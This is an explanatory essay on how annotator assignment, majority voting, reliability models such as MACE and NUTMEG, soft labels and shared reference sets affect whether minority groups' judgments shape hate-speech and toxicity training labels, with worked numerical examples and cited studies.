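To compare groups on single comments, Sachdeva and colleagues had to use the few comments that more than 50 people had labelled, and they present two as illustrations. One was an obscene insult to a Black woman, which Black annotators rated as more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white annotators did, though the two groups agreed on how violent it was. The other was an argument that women don't need to be funny because they can get sex without it. Women found this more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than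 men did, but both groups generally agreed that it wasn't hate speech. A project that asked only whether the comment was hate speech would therefore have found no real difference between men and women, however many labels it collected.

The usual way to choose k can also hide the problem. Kumar and colleagues chose five ratings after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. They calculated the share of raters who found each comment at least moderately toxic, and checked how soon a running average came within 10% of the share among all ten. Two ratings were enough for 37% of comments and five for 78%. Some of that convergence is automatic, since the first five ratings are half of the ten. More importantly, the test measures convergence to the average of the whole pool. If ten outsiders agree that a comment is harmless, the running average converges at once, whatever the targeted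 group would have said.

Random assignment also removes confounding only on average, so a small group can still receive an unrepresentative set of comments by chance. In the Berkeley corpus, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed to react distinctively to comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. This was an accident of sampling, because more Hindu annotators had happened to receive those comments, and they tended to rate them as not hateful. Such coincidences mostly even out in a group of thousands of annotators, but in a group of a few dozen they can look like a cultural difference, and a model trained on the data could learn them as one.

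### Letting workers choose

Random assignment rarely gives a group's members the items about them. Letting annotators choose their own items could improve this coverage, but only if members are more likely than outsiders to take items about their group. If they are r times as likely, and make up a share p of the pool, they supply rp / (rp + 1 − p) of the labels on such items. When Muslims are 2% of the pool and each item gets three labels (k = 3), an item about Muslims has a 6% chance of getting at least one label from a Muslim under random assignment. With self-selection, that chance rises to 16% if Muslims are three times as likely as outsiders to take the item, and falls to 2% if they are a third as likely.

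The larger problem is which members choose to label an item. Suppose that the 60% of Muslims who would find the airport joke toxic are half as likely to pick it as the 40% who would not, because they would rather not read it. About 43% of the labels from Muslims will then be "toxic", and the gap between Muslims and non-Muslims will nearly disappear. If they are instead twice as likely to pick it, because they want to report such jokes, the share will be 75%. Collecting more labels only makes the team more confident in the wrong figure. Random assignment yields few labels from Muslims, but they at least come from a fair sample of the Muslims in the pool.

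Workers' choices may have little to do with the content, though. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), a former worker describes turning to the platform after an illness forced her to work from home. She rejects the idea that people like her simply chose to accept low pay. Someone who depends on the income may label an upsetting item because it is the next one available. That would reduce the bias from avoidance, but a project should not rely on it.

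Most projects that assign items at random still involve some self-selection, because people decide whether to take part. Kumar and colleagues warned workers before they accepted the task that they might feel targeted or recall bad experiences, and anyone could move on to other work. This is good practice, but it means that the comments were randomly assigned only among people willing to read them. The warning evidently didn't drive away most LGBTQ+ workers, who made up 16% of the participants, compared with the 4.5% that Goyal and colleagues quote for the population. However, over half the participants were under 35, which may explain some of the difference, and those who left might have rated the comments differently from those who stayed.

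Self-selection could help a lot when a team wants examples of harm its filter misses and doesn't need to know how common that harm is, because volunteers can go looking for attacks on their own group.

### Where random assignment does little harm

Random assignment poses little risk to the representation of large groups. Women were 52% of Kumar and colleagues' participants. In such a pool, 89% of items get a label from at least one woman at k = 3, and 97% do at k = 5. Women are the majority of labellers on 53% of items at k = 3. A particular comment may still be labelled by few or no women, but women will not be systematically left out.

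Collecting many labels per item also gets groups of moderate size represented on most items. With 32 labels per item, the average in the D3CODE dataset, a group that makes up 13.4% of the pool has at least one label on 99% of items, and a group that makes up 4.5% has at least one on 77%. For a group that makes up only 0.6%, like Native Americans in Cheng and colleagues' sample, more than four-fifths of items still have no label from the group.

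Missing annotators matter less when they would have given the same answers as everyone else. Under random assignment, whether a panel includes the group is independent of whether the item divides opinion, so one can multiply the two probabilities. In *ModelCitizens*, Black annotators and outsiders disagreed on about 34% of the isolated posts about Black people. At k = 3, 65% of items have no African American annotator. If an ordinary dataset had the same rate of disagreement, about 22% of its posts about Black people would divide the two groups and have no African American label. Some of that disagreement is chance, so the real loss would be smaller. It would be close to zero for tasks where the groups rarely disagree, such as labelling photographs of cats and dogs.

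The rate of disagreement depends on the question raters are asked as well as the subject. The average ratings from Goyal and colleagues' pools differed by at least a point on over 12% of comments for toxicity, 8.5% for insults and 0.8% for profanity. Almost anyone can recognise a swear word, so a project that labels only profanity can safely assign items at random.

The pools' odds differed most on threats. The African American pool's odds of labelling a comment a threat were 1.40 times the control pool's, and the LGBTQ pool's were 1.22 times. Large differences were also rare for threats, appearing on no more than 0.5% of comments, probably because few news comments contain anything resembling a threat. A team that looked only at the overall rate of disagreement would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters who labels threats.

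## How majority votes and quality checks change the training labels

Even when an item is assigned to a member of the targeted group, that person's answer may be left out of the training data. A majority vote discards it if most of the other annotators disagree, and a quality check may remove the annotator for disagreeing too often.

### A vote among five people

Suppose a comment mocks gay couples with a phrase that many outsiders consider harmless. Each LGBTQ annotator labels it harmful with probability 0.9, and each other annotator does so with probability 0.4. LGBTQ people make up 4.5% of the annotator pool. The project randomly assigns five annotators to the comment and decides its label by majority vote.

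The probability q that one randomly chosen annotator votes "harmful" is:

q = 0.045 × 0.9 + 0.955 × 0.4 = 0.0405 + 0.382 = 0.4225

The comment gets the label "harmful" if three, four or five of the annotators vote that way:

P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ = 0.252 + 0.092 + 0.013 = 0.357

The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to choose which three, or which four, of the five annotators vote "harmful". By this formula, the comment gets that label about 36% of the time. The figure would be 99% if all five annotators were LGBTQ (q = 0.9) and 32% if none were. Including LGBTQ people in the pool in proportion to their share of the population therefore adds only four percentage points.

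| LGBTQ annotators among the five | How often this happens | Chance of the label "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 32% |
| 1 | 18.7% | 49% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 70% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 89% or higher |

Adding annotators makes the outcome worse. A panel of 21 randomly assigned annotators labels the comment "harmful" 23% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so about 6% of the time, because only 42% of the pool finds the comment harmful and a larger panel reflects the pool more closely.

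A larger group could change the result of this vote. If p is the group's share of the pool, q equals 0.4 + 0.5p, which passes one half once the group exceeds 20% of the pool. This threshold is low only because outsiders are fairly divided. If only one outsider in ten saw the harm, the group would have to be more than half of the pool, and with a group share of 4.5% the comment would be labelled "harmful" just 2% of the time.

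Majority voting can also amplify harm by labelling comments harmful that LGBTQ annotators rarely consider harmful. Suppose an LGBTQ annotator calls a comment harmful with probability 0.1 and any other annotator does so with probability 0.6. A majority vote of five randomly assigned annotators would then label it harmful 64% of the time, compared with less than 1% for five LGBTQ annotators.

### How datasets settle disagreements

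In the survey by Wang and colleagues, a simple majority vote was the most common way to settle disagreements between annotators. Some datasets used extra annotators or discarded disputed items, and eight settled disagreements in meetings. In 13 datasets, at least some items were seen by only one annotator, so there were no disagreements to settle on those items.

Discarding disputed items distorts the training data on comments like the one in the example more than majority voting does, though it may look more cautious. If the project keeps only items on which all five annotators agree, it discards 92% of such comments, and about five in six of those it keeps are labelled "not harmful". The filter therefore learns little about this kind of comment, and most of what it learns contradicts the targeted group's judgment.

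A few datasets instead resolve ties in favour of "hateful" or require fewer votes for it. If two votes out of five were enough, the comment's chance of being labelled "harmful" would rise from 36% to 70%, but more harmless comments would be mislabelled too. Suppose the dataset also has 9,000 harmless comments, and each annotator has a 10% chance of calling each one harmful. A majority vote would mislabel about 77 of them, and the two-vote rule about 730.

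Most of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed did not report annotator demographics, so outsiders can seldom check whose votes settled the labels. Only 33 reported gender, six sexual orientation and three political leanings, so at most six would let a reader work out how many LGBTQ annotators took part. Sixty-nine datasets described their quality checks unclearly or not at all. Twelve used tests to check annotators, and ten crowdsourced datasets selected workers on records such as their approval rate, the share of past work that earlier employers accepted. If those employers rejected work for departing from the majority, selecting workers by approval rate applies the same judgement to the next project.

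### Estimating reliability from agreement

Some projects give more weight to annotators who seem reliable, but they have to judge reliability without knowing the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where a true answer exists but nobody may know it. The method alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each annotator's errors, and it keeps a separate table of error rates for each person. For harm labels, the table would record how often the person gives each answer when the true label is "harmful" and when it is "not harmful". The method can therefore give a person's "not harmful" votes more weight than their "harmful" votes.

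A problem arises when a small group consistently sees some items differently. Suppose that LGBTQ annotators and outsiders agree on 70 of 100 items and hold opposite views on the other 30. Outsiders supply nearly all the labels, so the method's estimate of the correct labels matches their views. It then estimates that a careful LGBTQ annotator is 70% accurate, while outsiders, who make occasional slips, are 90% accurate.

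Suppose one of the 30 disputed items gets three LGBTQ annotators, who vote "harmful", and two outsiders, who vote "not harmful". For simplicity, this example assumes that each annotator is equally accurate on both kinds of item and that the two labels are initially equally likely. Each LGBTQ vote multiplies the odds of "harmful" by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and each outsider's vote divides them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The final odds are 2.33³/9², or about 0.16, a probability of 14%. The method therefore labels the item "not harmful", although a simple majority vote would have labelled it "harmful".

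Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced a widely used descendant of this method, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* to catch "spammers", workers who click through tasks without regard to the right answer. MACE assumes that annotator j tries on a given item with probability θ_j, called the annotator's competence, and that anyone who tries gives the true label. Anyone who doesn't try is assumed to pick a label by personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that people who try sometimes get the answer wrong, but assuming they are always right keeps the model simple.

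It also leaves no room for a careful annotator who sees things differently. The LGBTQ annotator in the example matches the estimated truth 70% of the time. If MACE assumes that she picks between the two labels at random when she isn't trying, then:

0.7 = θ + (1 − θ)/2, so θ = 0.4

MACE therefore treats her as careless on 60% of the items, although she was careful on all of them.

MACE works well on questions with settled answers. Hovy and colleagues tested it on tasks with expert-supplied answers, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best version's competence scores correlated with annotators' real accuracy at 0.90 or higher, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other annotators. MACE recovered the right label for 93% of the sentence pairs, compared with 90% for a majority vote. It can also leave its least certain items unlabelled, which improves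 accuracy on these tasks but would remove many disputed items from a hate speech dataset.

### When filters remove dissenters

MACE gives annotators different weights and does not remove anyone, but Hovy and colleagues suggest that projects could use its scores to decide whom to invite back and whom to block. They also warn against dropping the annotators who agree least with the others. This always raises the agreement score, however good those annotators' work was, and there is no natural point at which to stop until only one annotator is left.

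Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested what happens when projects remove the lowest scorers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were usable, because they needed data in which other checks, such as hidden test questions, had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, had rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by MACE, by agreement with others and by a third method called CrowdTruth, then removed more and more people from the bottom of each list.

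The filters were poor at finding spammers. Because most annotators are not spammers, removing nobody classifies 85% of them correctly in the first dataset and 81% in the second. In the worker survey, no method did better than that. In the safety data, MACE and the agreement score did slightly better when they removed the lowest 2–4% of annotators. When more than about 5% were removed, every method moved the average answers further from those of the genuine annotators, and most reduced the variety of opinion.

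One reason is that the filters work best against people who click at random. Most of the real spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always answers "not harmful" can often agree with the majority, while a careful dissenter looks erratic. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using other evidence, such as time spent on the task and test questions with unambiguous answers.

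The study shows that filters remove dissenters, but they did not check whether the filters removed members of some social groups more than others. If members of a minority dissent more often, the filters would remove proportionally more of them. Filtering could also distort research on whether groups differ. Fleisig and colleagues note that the creators of POPQUORN used MACE to exclude annotators below a competence cut-off. Maurer and colleagues later found no statistically significant demographic effects in that dataset, but the filter may already have removed some of the people who differed most.

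### Screening people before they start

Many projects test candidates before hiring them, and a test can exclude dissenters too if its answer key comes from people with a different view. Suppose researchers label 100 test items themselves and set a pass mark of 75%. A careful gay candidate who disagrees with them only on 30 items about gay people scores 70% and fails, while a less careful outsider who makes 20 random mistakes scores 80% and passes. With ten such items instead of 30, the gay candidate would score 90% and pass. The harm therefore depends on how many disputed items the test includes, and a project can avoid most of it by testing only on clear cases.

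OpenAI used a test of this kind to choose contractors to write and rank answers for training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers labelled prompts and answers for sensitive content, including toxic, sexual, violent and political material, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also compared candidates' rankings of answers with their own and graded candidates' replies to sensitive prompts. The cut-offs, which they applied flexibly, were 75% agreement on each of the first two tests and six points out of seven on the third.

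The company tried to cover different groups. It said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic traits, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, and considered their answers. This might bring in people who know a group's coded language, but it relies on candidates judging their own ability, and those with the right knowledge still had to agree with the researchers. The paper doesn't report which candidates failed to do so, or on which items.

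OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and 19 answered an anonymous survey. Ten of them identified as Southeast Asian, six as white, two as Black, and none as Middle Eastern or Indigenous. The survey did not ask about religion or sexual orientation.

Other developers selected labellers differently. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six families of language models. For Llama 2, Meta tested candidates partly on whether their answers fitted its guidelines on sensitive topics. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that they had not filtered workers by agreement because they hoped to get more varied data, but they did favour the most prolific workers, which is also a form of filtering. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also describes researchers selecting the labellers who agree with them most as "super raters".

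How developers now select annotators is largely unknown. Chalkidis found almost nothing about it in the documentation of newer models up to mid-2025. Some developers reported that models now generate most of their training data. This leaves fewer people to screen, but any remaining human labels could have a wide influence if they shape the models that generate the rest of the data.

### One true label for each group

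Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to separate careless answers from consistent differences between groups. It keeps most of MACE but assumes that each item has one true label per group, rather than a single true label for everyone. An annotator who tries gives their own group's label, and one who doesn't try answers by habit, as in MACE. The careful LGBTQ annotator from the earlier example would no longer get a lower competence score for disagreeing with outsiders, because NUTMEG compares her with other LGBTQ annotators.

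The first experiment used simulated data so that the researchers knew the right answers. They simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and randomly assigned five of them to each of 500 items. On some items the two groups held opposite views. As the share of these items grew, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and MACE got the minority's labels wrong more often. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's labels, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its competence scores correlated at 0.81 with annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

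NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had fewer minority labels. With a 20% minority and five labels per item, about a third of the items have no minority annotator. For these items, NUTMEG can estimate the minority's answer from its average answer on other items that the majority labelled the same way. All the items that the majority called harmless and no minority annotator saw therefore get the same estimate. That estimate may be right on average, but it cannot identify the particular items whose harm the majority missed.

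In the second experiment, Ivey and colleagues varied the size of the minority and the number of labels per item. The groups disagreed on 20% of items, and 10% of answers were careless. With a 30% minority, five labels per item were enough for NUTMEG to get 92% of the minority's labels right. A 10% minority needed more than 15 labels per item for the same accuracy.

These two results fit the arithmetic of random assignment. Five labels per item with a 30% minority share and 15 labels with a 10% share both give an average of 1.5 minority labels per item. But 17% of items have no minority label in the first case and 21% in the second, and with a 10% share it takes about 17 labels per item to reach 17%. NUTMEG makes better use of the labels a project has, but the project still has to collect enough of them.

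The 92% is only 12 points better than giving the minority the majority's true labels, which would have been right on the 80% of items where the groups agreed. If all of NUTMEG's errors fell on the disputed items, it got only 60% of those right. The simulation also assumed that everyone in a group shares one view, so a single careful answer reveals it. One answer reveals much less when a group splits 60–40, as Muslims do over the airport joke in the earlier example. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more than their model allows.

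The third experiment used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from POPQUORN. Ivey and colleagues trained language models on NUTMEG's labels, majority votes, MACE's labels and every annotator's individual labels. They measured how closely each model's predictions matched the spread of answers within each demographic group, using annotators whose labels were not used in training. For politeness, the model trained on NUTMEG's labels did best. For offensiveness, which is closer to hate speech, the models did not differ significantly.

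Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions on offensiveness in this dataset varied between individuals rather than between groups. The earlier filtering with MACE may also have contributed. The team left out any group that supplied 5% or less of the labels, so the results don't cover very small groups. In most general annotator pools, that cut-off would probably exclude LGBTQ people, Muslims and Jews.

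### Keeping every label

A project can avoid choosing a winner by training on *soft labels*, the proportions of annotators who chose each answer, as Jigsaw did for Perspective API. With s as the share of "harmful" votes and f as the model's predicted probability of "harmful", training on soft labels tries to minimise:

L = −[s log f + (1 − s) log(1 − f)]

This is smallest when f equals s, so the model learns to predict how divided the annotators were. Treating each annotator's answer as a separate training example has the same target. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes another version, in which the model is trained on one randomly drawn answer per item on each pass through the data and moves towards that target over many passes.

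The advantage of soft labels is clearest where a majority vote would hide a small amount of dissent. In the earlier case, LGBTQ annotators see harm with probability 0.9 and outsiders with probability 0.1. A model that trains on thousands of such comments learns roughly their average label, which is 0.02 with majority votes from five random annotators and 0.14 with soft labels. If the platform's reviewers read comments from the highest score down, as in the triage that Tonneau and colleagues describe, the higher score might be enough for someone to look at the comment. It is still far below the 0.9 that LGBTQ annotators' own labels would give.

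Studies of other tasks also favour keeping annotators' differing labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that soft labels improved accuracy over majority labels by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on ambiguous images, and by much less on clear ones. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison in which soft labels and separate individual labels both beat more elaborate methods. It adds that such comparisons measure how well a model reproduces the spread of human answers, not whether it makes good decisions.

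The politeness result from NUTMEG seems to show the opposite, since the model trained on individual labels did worse than the one trained on NUTMEG's. This may be because Ivey and colleagues gave each annotator a separate output layer, which had to learn from that person's labels alone, whereas a soft label pools the labels of everyone who judged the item. The individual labels also contained the careless answers that NUTMEG tries to remove.

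A soft label does not record who dissented. If one annotator in five calls a comment harmful, the soft label is 0.2 whether that vote came from the only gay annotator on the panel or from someone outside the group who misclicked. To tell these cases apart, the project has to store each answer with an annotator ID and, if the annotator agrees to share it, information about the groups they belong to. It can then try a different rule for combining the answers, which is impossible once only the majority label remains. Xu and Jurgens point out that collecting information about annotators' groups carries risks, including to their privacy.

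No method of storing or weighting labels can supply answers that the project never collected. In the earlier example, about 188 of the 200 items about Muslims had answers only from non-Muslims, so keeping every answer would not show how Muslims would have labelled those items. The project could train a model to predict the missing answers, but it would have only about 12 labels from Muslim annotators on such items to train it with.

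## Shared sets of items that include disputed cases

Randomly assigning a few annotators to each item leaves most items about a small group without an answer from any member of that group. A project can still find out how the group's judgements differ from other people's by giving every annotator the same small set of items, called a *shared set* or reference set. The set should include some *disputed items*, on which annotators or groups of annotators disagree, because nearly everyone gives the same answer to the obvious cases.

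### Why annotators need items in common

Suppose that two annotators, Amina and Ben, rate toxicity from 0 to 10. Each gets 20 comments, and no comment goes to both. Amina's ratings average 6 and Ben's average 4. Either Amina is stricter or her comments were worse. In the notation used earlier, b is how bad an item seems to people in general and a is an annotator's usual strictness. Leaving aside carelessness and reactions to particular items, the gap is:

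6 − 4 = (b̄_Amina − b̄_Ben) + (a_Amina − a_Ben)

Here b̄ is the average of b over the comments that each person received. Any two differences that add up to 2 fit the data. Random assignment makes a large difference in b̄ less likely but doesn't rule it out. If b has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the averages of two random sets of 20 comments will typically differ by about 0.8 points.

Suppose both annotators also rate the same six comments. The b terms are identical for these comments and cancel out, so any difference between the two averages comes from the annotators. If both average 5 on the shared comments, they are equally strict, and Amina's other comments must have been worse. If she averages 6 and he averages 4, her strictness explains the whole gap on their other comments.

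Annotators can also be compared indirectly. If Amina and Ben label some of the same comments, and Ben and Carla label others in common, adding the two differences in strictness estimates how strict Amina is relative to Carla. The errors accumulate, so if each difference has a standard error of 0.5 points, their sum has a standard error of about 0.7.

Common items reveal a group-specific reaction only if some of them are about the group. Suppose that Amina is Muslim, Ben is not, and the six common comments are all about football. Both average 5 on them. In their separate batches, Amina gives the comments about Muslims an average of 8 and Ben gives his an average of 5. Amina may react more strongly to such comments, or hers may have been nastier, and the football comments cannot settle which. If the common set also contains comments about Muslims, and Amina averages 7 on those to Ben's 5, the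 calculation is:

(7 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 2

Amina is therefore two points more sensitive than Ben to comments about Muslims, after allowing for how strict each is in general. One pair of annotators is weak evidence about Muslims as a group, so the project needs many Muslims and many non-Muslims to label the same comments. It also needs separate items for each group of interest, because Amina's reaction to comments about Muslims does not predict how a gay annotator will react to comments about gay people.

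Very clear items are a poor choice for a shared set. If 98% of outsiders already call a comment toxic, the rate among members of the targeted group can be at most two percentage points higher. Clear items also provide little information about an annotator's strictness. In the yes-or-no version of the Rasch model, the information that one answer gives about strictness is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a "yes". This is 0.25 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and about 0.01 when a "yes" is 99% certain, so about 25 answers of the second kind provide as much information as one of the first.

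### How the Berkeley team linked its annotators

The Berkeley hate speech corpus uses a design of this kind. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes a reference set of 80 comments, ten for each of the eight levels on a scale from supportive speech to genocide. Sachdeva and colleagues later described the same corpus with 70 reference comments and seven levels, omitting the level called "bias".

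The team first used predictive models to sort the ordinary comments into five bins, according to whether they seemed to concern an identity group and how hateful they seemed. It then drew comments from across the bins to make groups of four that ran from mild to severe. It put each group of four into four randomly chosen batches, so that every comment would get four ratings. Each batch contained five of these groups, or 20 ordinary comments, plus six comments from the reference set. Each annotator received one batch at random.

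The six reference comments were spread across the levels, so every annotator saw a wide range of hatefulness. (The paper describes eight levels in one place and six in another, so the exact rule for the draw is unclear.) If each annotator saw six comments from a set of 70 or 80, two annotators picked at random would have none in common about 60% of the time. Most comparisons therefore relied on chains of other annotators, like the one from Amina to Carla.

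Kennedy and colleagues checked that these chains connected everyone. In the network linking each annotator to the comments they rated, no two points were more than six links apart, and the average distance was 3.6 links. The annotators' estimated severities had a reliability of 0.94 out of 1, so the model could distinguish strict annotators from lenient ones well.

The design was less suited to measuring reactions to particular groups. Kennedy and colleagues chose reference comments about a variety of groups, but they selected each annotator's six comments by level, not by the group targeted. If two of the 80 comments were about Muslims, only about 15% of annotators would have received at least one of them. The team also preferred clear examples to disputed ones. After the ratings came in, some reference comments seemed to belong in a neighbouring level, and the team considered replacing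 ambiguous comments with clearer ones. Doing so makes sense for calibrating a scale, but it could remove the comments that groups of annotators disagree about most.

The labelling form may also have narrowed the differences between groups. It underlined known slurs, and annotators who moved the mouse over one saw a note naming the group it might insult. This gave outsiders some of the knowledge that members of that group might already have had.

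### Comparing groups on a single comment

Each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. About 10% of the annotators in the public data are Black, so a typical reference comment would have about 50 to 120 ratings from Black annotators before any quality checks. Only 0.7% of the annotators are Muslim, so even this design would give about four to eight ratings from Muslims, too few to measure how Muslims as a group judged one comment.

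It did let Sachdeva and colleagues compare Black and white annotators on the insult to a Black woman, and women and men on the comment about female comedians. For each comment, they tested whether one group's ratings tended to rank higher than the other's on five of the ten questions. Black and white annotators differed on four questions, but two of those differences met only a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Women and men differed on three questions, all with p-values below 0.01, so the evidence for that comment was stronger.

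The paper uses the two comments to motivate its statistical models and warns that other comments may not show such clear patterns. The two comments are good evidence that groups can judge the same words differently, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

### What a shared set costs

Suppose a project has 1,000 annotators, 4.5% of whom are LGBTQ. An ordinary item with five labels gets an average of 0.225 labels from LGBTQ annotators. An item that everyone labels gets about 45. Six such items use 6,000 labels, enough for 1,200 ordinary items. At the 17 cents a label that Rahman and colleagues paid, the six items would cost $1,020.

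The Berkeley team used more ratings in total on reference comments, which took up six of every 26 ratings, or 23%. Across roughly 10,000 annotators, that is about 60,000 ratings, enough to give another 15,000 comments four ratings each.

A project can also spread the same 6,000 labels over more items by giving each annotator six items from a larger set, as the Berkeley team did. The table shows how this affects the comparison on any one item. It assumes that 60% of one group and 40% of the other would call the item toxic, a gap of 20 percentage points.

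| Items in the set | Labels per item | LGBTQ labels per item | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 45 | 7 points |
| 12 | 500 | 22.5 | 11 points |
| 24 | 250 | 11.3 | 15 points |
| 80 | 75 | 3.4 | 27 points |

The project can detect a 20-point gap on each item if it uses six items, but not if it uses 80. However, six items are a very small sample of what people write about LGBTQ people. If the true gap varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap over six randomly chosen items has a standard error of at least 20/√6, or about 8 points, however many people label them. With 80 items, that minimum falls to about 2 points. A team that wants to understand particular comments should therefore share a few items widely, while a team that wants to know the average gap needs more items.

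Covering several groups takes many labels. With six items for each of the eight groups in *ModelCitizens*, 1,000 annotators would have to label 48 shared items each. Those 48,000 labels would be enough for 9,600 ordinary items at five labels each. The shared items would take each person about an hour and a half at the pace of the Berkeley annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment. A single toxicity question would take much less time, but members of a targeted group would still have to read every item in the set that attacks their group.

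Most of the outsiders' labels are unnecessary. With 45 labels from LGBTQ annotators and 200 from outsiders, the standard error is 8 points, almost as low as with all 955 outsiders. But the project can avoid collecting the extra labels only if it knows which annotators are LGBTQ before it assigns the items.

### Finding disputed items with a pilot

A simple way to find disputed items is to collect five labels for each item in a trial batch and keep the items whose labels split three to two. This works for items that are ambiguous to everybody. If every annotator is equally likely to say "harmful" or "not harmful", the labels will split three to two about 63% of the time.

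The method is much worse at finding harm that mainly one group notices. In the earlier example, LGBTQ annotators call a comment harmful with probability 0.9 and other annotators do so with probability 0.1. If 4.5% of the pool is LGBTQ, a randomly chosen annotator calls the comment harmful with probability 0.136. The chance that all five annotators call it harmless is 0.864^5, or 48%, and the chance of a three-to-two split is only about 14%. A pilot with random assignment therefore has the same weakness as the dataset it is meant to check, because an item that no LGBTQ annotator has seen may not look disputed.

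An item may look disputed only by chance. Suppose that a pilot collects five labels per item and contains 1,000 items that 10% of annotators would call harmful and 50 items that half of them would. About 81 of the 1,000 items will split three to two by chance, along with about 31 of the 50. If the team selects these 112 items, the minority has 40% of the votes on each one. But if hundreds of people then relabel them, an average of only about 21% will call them harmful, because most of the selected items are ones that only 10% of annotators would call harmful.

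Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also affects items selected for a large gap between groups. The team can avoid it by choosing items using one set of labels and measuring the disagreement using another. The pilot should also include several members of each group of interest, so the team can look for gaps between groups as well as overall disagreement.

### Predictions and nominations

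A team could instead use a model to predict which items people will disagree about. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* presents a model that predicts an individual's rating from the text and the annotator's identity and demographics. On the toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, the model had a smaller average error than the comparison models for every demographic group tested. The paper does not use the model to select items, but a team could rank unlabelled items by the predicted gap between groups and send the top ones to every annotator.

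Predicting disagreement is practical for a whole corpus, unlike running a pilot. But the model can learn only from groups and expressions that appear in its training data. If few Muslims labelled comments about Muslims, it has little data for predicting where they would disagree with others. It may also miss a dog whistle that is too new to appear in the data.

Members of the affected groups could also nominate items. A Muslim organisation might supply jokes whose harm non-Muslims tend to miss, and remarks by Muslims that filters wrongly remove. This avoids the pilot's blind spot because the search starts with people who know what to look for. But the nominators may have stronger or more political views than other members of their group, so their nominations should determine only which items go into the set, and the annotators should supply the labels. The team should also ask for harmless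 items that outsiders flag, since asking only for "harmful" examples would turn up missed harm but very little amplified harm.

### Written criteria

Researchers can also define in advance what a disputed item looks like. *Activating the Annotator* uses four criteria:

- The post reads as a policy concern, cultural commentary or a factual claim, and an uninformed reader would not flag it at first.
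- A reader with experience of the targeted group would plausibly take it to mean something different.
- It borrows ideas or phrasing from communities that want to exclude the group.
- It contains no slurs, calls for harm or direct dehumanisation.

To address a weakness of pilots, the second criterion excludes posts that people dispute only because the wording is vague. The researchers produced 30 synthetic posts that met all four criteria, ten each on immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality. They recruited 104 annotators in the United States and Canada, half of whom had relevant personal experience, and each annotator labelled all ten posts on one topic.

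Annotators who labelled in the ordinary way agreed little about the posts (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.11). But average harm ratings did not differ significantly between annotators with relevant experience and those without it (p = 0.61), the two groups that the criteria were supposed to separate.

There are several possible reasons. Insiders may have seen more harm in some posts and less in others, so the differences cancelled out. The groups were also broad. The insiders for religion, for instance, came from several minority faiths, and a Hindu has no special knowledge of coded language about Jews. With only 24 people labelling the posts on religion, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result means a team shouldn't assume an item divides two groups just because researchers expected it to.

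The study's main purpose was to test whether annotators judge differently after thinking about their own lives. Before labelling, 60 of them read about a public dispute related to their topic, discussed it with a chatbot, and received a short first-person account of what they had said. Their harm ratings averaged 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the 44 who went straight to labelling (p = 0.029).

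They also disagreed more among themselves, with an alpha of 0.07. This makes it less likely that the exercise simply nudged everyone towards the answer the researchers seemed to want, though it doesn't rule that out. In a sample of written explanations, about half of those from the first group drew on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a type of rhetoric, compared with about a fifth of those from the second group. Some people cited their own background as a reason to see less harm.

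The measured gap between groups on a shared set therefore depends partly on how the project presents the task. Annotators who see the shared items on a special form that asks about their identity may judge them differently than they would in an ordinary batch. Mixing the shared items in with the others, as the Berkeley team did, avoids this problem.

### Why hard cases exaggerate typical differences

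*Activating the Annotator* describes its effects as an upper bound on those in a general corpus, because it uses only the hardest cases. Any gap that a team measures only on disputed items is likewise an upper bound. Suppose that the gap between Muslims and others is 30 percentage points on disputed items and 2 points on the rest, and that 5% of the items about Muslims are disputed. The average gap is then 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 2, or 3.4 points. A team that used only disputed items would measure a gap almost nine times as large.

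A single item can be misleading about how groups differ. *Just a strange pic* (2025) had a diverse group of annotators judge the safety of AI-generated images. For one image, whose prompt involved the n-word, every non-Black annotator chose "unsafe" and every Black annotator chose "safe". Someone who saw only this item would conclude that race determined the answer. Across the study, demographic groups did rate images differently, but the results gave no sign that this was because they were particularly sensitive to depictions of their own identity.

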